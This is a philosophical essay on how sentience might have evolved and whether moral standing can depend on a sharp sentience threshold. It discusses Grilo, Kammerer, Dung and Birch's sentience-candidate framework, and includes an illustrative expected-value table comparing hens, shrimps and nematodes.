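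In a large population, even a slight disadvantage can prevent a trait from spreading by chance. Suppose that a genetic variant producing feeling brings no benefit, and that each copy lowers reproductive success by a thousandth of 1 per cent. Its chance of spreading to every animal is about 1 in 25,000 in a population of 10,000, nearly as high as if it did no harm, but practically zero in a population of a million. Small sea creatures often live in very large populations, so feeling is unlikely to have spread through them by accident if it lowered reproductive success even slightly. It would not have had this problem if it was a by-product of something more useful.

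Humphrey's guess that feeling evolved in a few hundred generations looks optimistic for a new mutation. To spread through a population of 10,000 animals in 300 generations, the mutation would need an advantage of about 6.6 per cent per copy. Selection can be that strong, as when insects evolve resistance to a pesticide, but it usually isn't.

The mutation would also have to occur first. Suppose it arises once in every 100 million copies of the gene per generation, a typical rate for a change to a single letter of DNA. Among 10,000 animals, it would arise about once in 5,000 generations. Even with a 10 per cent advantage, most of these mutations would die out, and the average wait for a successful one would be about 28,000 generations. In a population of a million, the average wait would be only about 280 generations, and the mutation would then take about 290 more to spread. Humphrey's sequence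 involves several changes, so the whole process could take longer.

His figure is more plausible if the variants were already common. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 440 generations to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the copies in a population, and one with a 2 per cent advantage takes about 220. Variants that affected how the brain was wired might already have been present in the population, for other reasons or by chance, until a change of habitat or body temperature made them useful. Feeling could then have become widespread within a few hundred generations without any new mutation.

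But how fast the variants spread depends on all their effects. If they strengthen a feedback loop that helps an animal find food, and feeling comes with the loop, they will spread just as fast whether or not the feeling itself helps.

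## Does moral standing turn on a trivial difference?

If the mutation that let Mildred feel changed almost nothing else about her, did it change how much she matters? Grilo pressed Alonso on a question of this kind. His objection is an argument against holding two popular views together:

1. A creature matters morally for its own sake only if it is sentient.
2. Sentience is categorical.
3. So two creatures could differ by almost nothing, and one would have some moral value while the other had exactly none.
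4. So small a difference can't separate some moral value from none.

If biology varies smoothly, the first two claims lead to the third, which contradicts the fourth. Grilo would therefore treat sentience as graded and give every organism at least a little moral value. He would also accept "sentient" as a yes-or-no term, as long as creatures that aren't sentient could still matter morally.

### Small causes with large effects

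Someone who holds the first two claims can deny the fourth. A slightly weaker dose of anaesthetic can leave a patient able to feel an operation, and few people would think the pain matters less because the dose was almost strong enough. Similarly, two animals might differ in a single receptor, but if only one of them ever feels pain, they differ in something that matters a great deal.

This answers Grilo when the small difference causes a large one, as it did in the model circuit that jumped from rest to full activity. But his two creatures differ only in one minute detail, and their neurons are doing the same things. A dualist can say that one of them has something important that the other lacks. For a materialist, feeling is part of a creature's physical state, so two creatures in nearly identical states are unlikely to differ greatly in feeling, unless the right theory makes feeling depend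 on an exact physical boundary.

The surgical patient also has moral standing whether or not the drug works. The dose affects the patient's welfare, while Grilo asks what gives a creature moral standing.

### Starting from almost nothing

Another reply is that moral value varies with how much a creature can feel. If the strength of feeling grew from zero after the onset, an animal just past that point would have had almost no moral value, and its unfeeling twin would have had none. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends a similar position, the moderate discontinuity view, which holds that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference to the moral status of beings close to it.

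Strictly speaking, Grilo's fourth claim rules this out too, because the value still goes from exactly zero to something. But so does a bank balance that goes from zero to a millionth of a penny, and nobody finds that objectionable. The fourth claim is plausible because it seems wrong for a trivial difference to have serious moral consequences, and here the consequences are also trivial.

Grilo's own proposal also has trouble with the strict version. If every organism has some value and other things have none, adding a molecule or two could still turn lifeless matter with no value into an organism with some. To avoid this, he would have to give everything some value, which might change less than it seems to. Gottlieb and Fischer, in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, conclude that panpsychism would probably greatly enlarge the circle of beings that matter but have little practical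 significance.

This is less reassuring for organisms, because they can be so numerous. A human body contains roughly 40 trillion bacteria. If each counted a trillionth as much as a person, the bacteria in one body would together count as much as 40 people, and a course of antibiotics would be a moral disaster. Grilo could choose a smaller weight, but requiring it to be above zero doesn't determine how small it should be.

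Tying value to intensity works only if the first feelings were weak. Dolores, whose only feeling was severe pain, is a counterexample if a creature like her is possible, as Alonso allows. His moral concern is mainly with severe suffering, and he says he would be reassured if simple sentient animals could feel only mild pain. So if the first feelings were mild, he would not have prioritized the animals that had them, even though he thinks they really differed from their unfeeling relatives.

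### Does value depend on feeling at all?

Alonso replied to Grilo that feeling and having moral value are separate matters. He and Schuck-Paim designed their test for sentience to establish whether anything feels good or bad to an animal, and he says it does not assign moral worth. He also points out that the smoothness of biology doesn't show that every organism has moral value, and that this claim would need its own argument.

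He is right that no fact about neurons could establish the first claim in Grilo's argument. But anyone who accepts that claim on moral grounds and agrees with Alonso about the second must still accept the third.

A weaker version of the first claim would soften the result. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the moral status of animals*, defends a "higher priority principle", on which interests that register in a being's conscious experience, for example as pain or pleasure, deserve more weight than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. This leaves open whether the unconscious being's interests count for less or for nothing. If they counted for a tenth as much, both of Grilo's creatures would matter, but one would matter ten times as much as the other, which Grilo might find almost as hard to accept.

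Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, rejects the first claim. He uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for any kind of felt experience. He thinks philosophers treat it as a "magic bullet", a single property that divides the creatures that matter most from the rest, and he argues that materialists should stop doing so.

One of his reasons is that it may often be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious. If consciousness in humans is some brain process, other species will have processes that resemble it in some respects and not in others, and in some cases whether the resemblance is close enough will depend only on how we choose to use the word "conscious". Whom we may harm shouldn't depend on that choice.

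Kammerer's other reason would apply even if sentience had a perfectly sharp boundary. People are unusually sure that pain is bad because they seem to see its badness directly in introspection. But materialists already think introspection misleads us about pain by making it seem simple and non-physical. If it does, Kammerer argues, we shouldn't trust it so completely about pain's badness, and our belief that pain is bad is no more secure than many other moral convictions, some of which people have later abandoned.

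Kammerer suggests basing moral standing on desire instead of feeling. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and researchers can study what animals want by watching what they do. Desires range from a very simple animal's attraction to food through to a person's wish to go on caring about someone. Kammerer advises against looking for another all-or-nothing property to replace sentience.

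In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung (2024) replies that morality has borderline cases anyway. Suppose you ought to give $10 a month to charity but aren't obliged to give a million. One more cent can't take you from a definite duty to no duty, so for some amounts there is no definite answer to whether you must give them. Dung adds that any other physical basis for moral status, including preferences and rationality, will have borderline cases too.

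This also weakens the support Grilo can get from Kammerer. The first animal to want anything had a parent almost exactly like it. Kammerer can say that the simplest desires matter very little, but someone who bases morality on feeling can say the same of the faintest feelings.

Dung also argues that introspection is reliable about many things, such as whether we are in pain or smelling chocolate, and that the judgement that pain is bad, unlike the judgement that pain is non-physical, doesn't conflict with materialism. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) replies that Dung's claim is too weak. Dung argues only that felt experience sometimes contributes to value, which implies almost nothing about two nearly identical beings of which only one is sentient. To treat those two very differently, we would need to know that a felt pain is much worse than the most similar unfelt state.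 Kammerer doubts that we can learn this through introspection, since it has already been wrong about what makes felt states special.

That is a good objection to relying on introspection alone, but Dung has other evidence. When people compare two operations that do the same damage, one with anaesthetic and one without, they judge the second to be much worse. Desire also seems to be a plausible basis for moral standing partly because of the feeling involved. A starved nematode moves towards carbon dioxide, so in a minimal sense it may want to get there. But if the worm feels nothing when it is kept away, it is hard to see why being kept away would be bad for it.

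### Acting without knowing where the line is

If two creatures differed as little as Grilo imagines, all the evidence about one would apply equally to the other. Nobody could tell which was sentient, so nobody could justify treating them differently. The practical difficulty is how to treat the many living animals whose sentience is in doubt.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch illustrates the danger of guessing wrongly with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who became unresponsive at 26 after inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it had been to have her mouth suctioned, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

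Birch calls an animal or other system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify welfare risks and design precautions. A candidate needn't be more likely than not to feel. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses, many crabs and lobsters, and adult insects. Spiders and insect larvae are "investigation priorities", which means researchers should urgently find out more. Single-celled organisms are neither, because the theories that imply they feel are too speculative to guide policy.

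Recognising an animal as a candidate creates a duty to consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't settle how people should treat the animal. Birch wants citizens' panels to debate the precautions. A panel would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than it reasonably needs to, and is consistent with how society handles similar risks. Birch himself thinks it would be proportionate to ban octopus farming and boiling candidate animals alive without stunning them first.

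Candidacy also has a cutoff, so two species with nearly the same evidence could fall on opposite sides of it. Grilo's objection is weak here because the cutoff determines when people must start discussing precautions, and they can move it when they learn more.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim extend the worry to artificial systems. If feeling needs little machinery to begin, engineers who copy the way simple brains combine information and assign value to it might create feeling without meaning to, and the biological drawbacks that may limit pain in animals would not apply. They do not claim that any existing system is sentient.

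Instead of using Birch's categories, we could weight each animal's interests by the probability that it feels anything. Suppose a charity can spare one of three groups of animals an hour of its worst pain. For each group, the table shows the number of animals multiplied by the probability that they feel and by how intense their worst pain would be, compared with a hen's, if they do.

| Group | Number | Probability of feeling | Intensity compared with a hen's | Expected benefit |
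|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | 100 | 95% | 1 | 95 |
| Shrimps | 10,000 | 40% | 0.02 | 80 |
| Nematodes | 100 million | 0.1% | 0.001 | 100 |

The 40 per cent for shrimps comes from a book on comparing welfare across species, edited by Bob Fischer. The other figures are invented. On these numbers, the charity should help the nematodes.

The method avoids sudden jumps, because a slightly higher probability of sentience gives an animal only slightly more weight. The 40 per cent is the probability that shrimps are sentient, not their degree of sentience. The expected benefit of 80 is a weighted average of two possibilities, a benefit of 200 if shrimps feel and none if they don't.

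The weakness of this calculation is that it depends on numbers nobody can check. If the probability for nematodes is 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit falls from 100 to 10 and they drop to last place. Intensity can matter even more. Being certain that shrimps feel would multiply their total by only 2.5, but the estimate of how intensely they feel could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* similarly argues that someone could be certain that shrimps feel pain and still think they feel too little to be a priority.

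Birch avoids the nematode result by keeping very improbable theories out of policy discussions, where he fears they would crowd out better-supported ones. Under his approach, nematodes warrant research but not yet precautions. Small probabilities can still justify some precautions. A commenter on the same post calculates that driving 10 kilometres in Great Britain without a seatbelt causes an extra death about once in 73 million trips, yet people fasten their belts. But fastening a belt takes only a few seconds, so the comparison mainly supports precautions that require similarly little effort.

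Probabilities of this kind make sense only if there is a hidden fact about whether the animal feels. If the animal is a borderline case, there is no such fact, and Birch considers several other rules. We could treat the animal either way, provided we were consistent, or we could always treat it as conscious when it might suffer. We could also treat it as conscious but give priority, or just extra weight, to animals that are definitely conscious.

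Birch finds all of these rules troubling if the indeterminacy is widespread. Suppose "conscious" could equally well refer to a brain mechanism that only mammals have or to a function that bird brains also perform. Giving priority to definite cases would then favour mammals because their brains are built like ours, and a bird species that had learned to reason about ethics could use the same rule to put humans last. Birch worries less about the borderline cases produced by gradual evolution, because he expects few living species, if any, to be among them.
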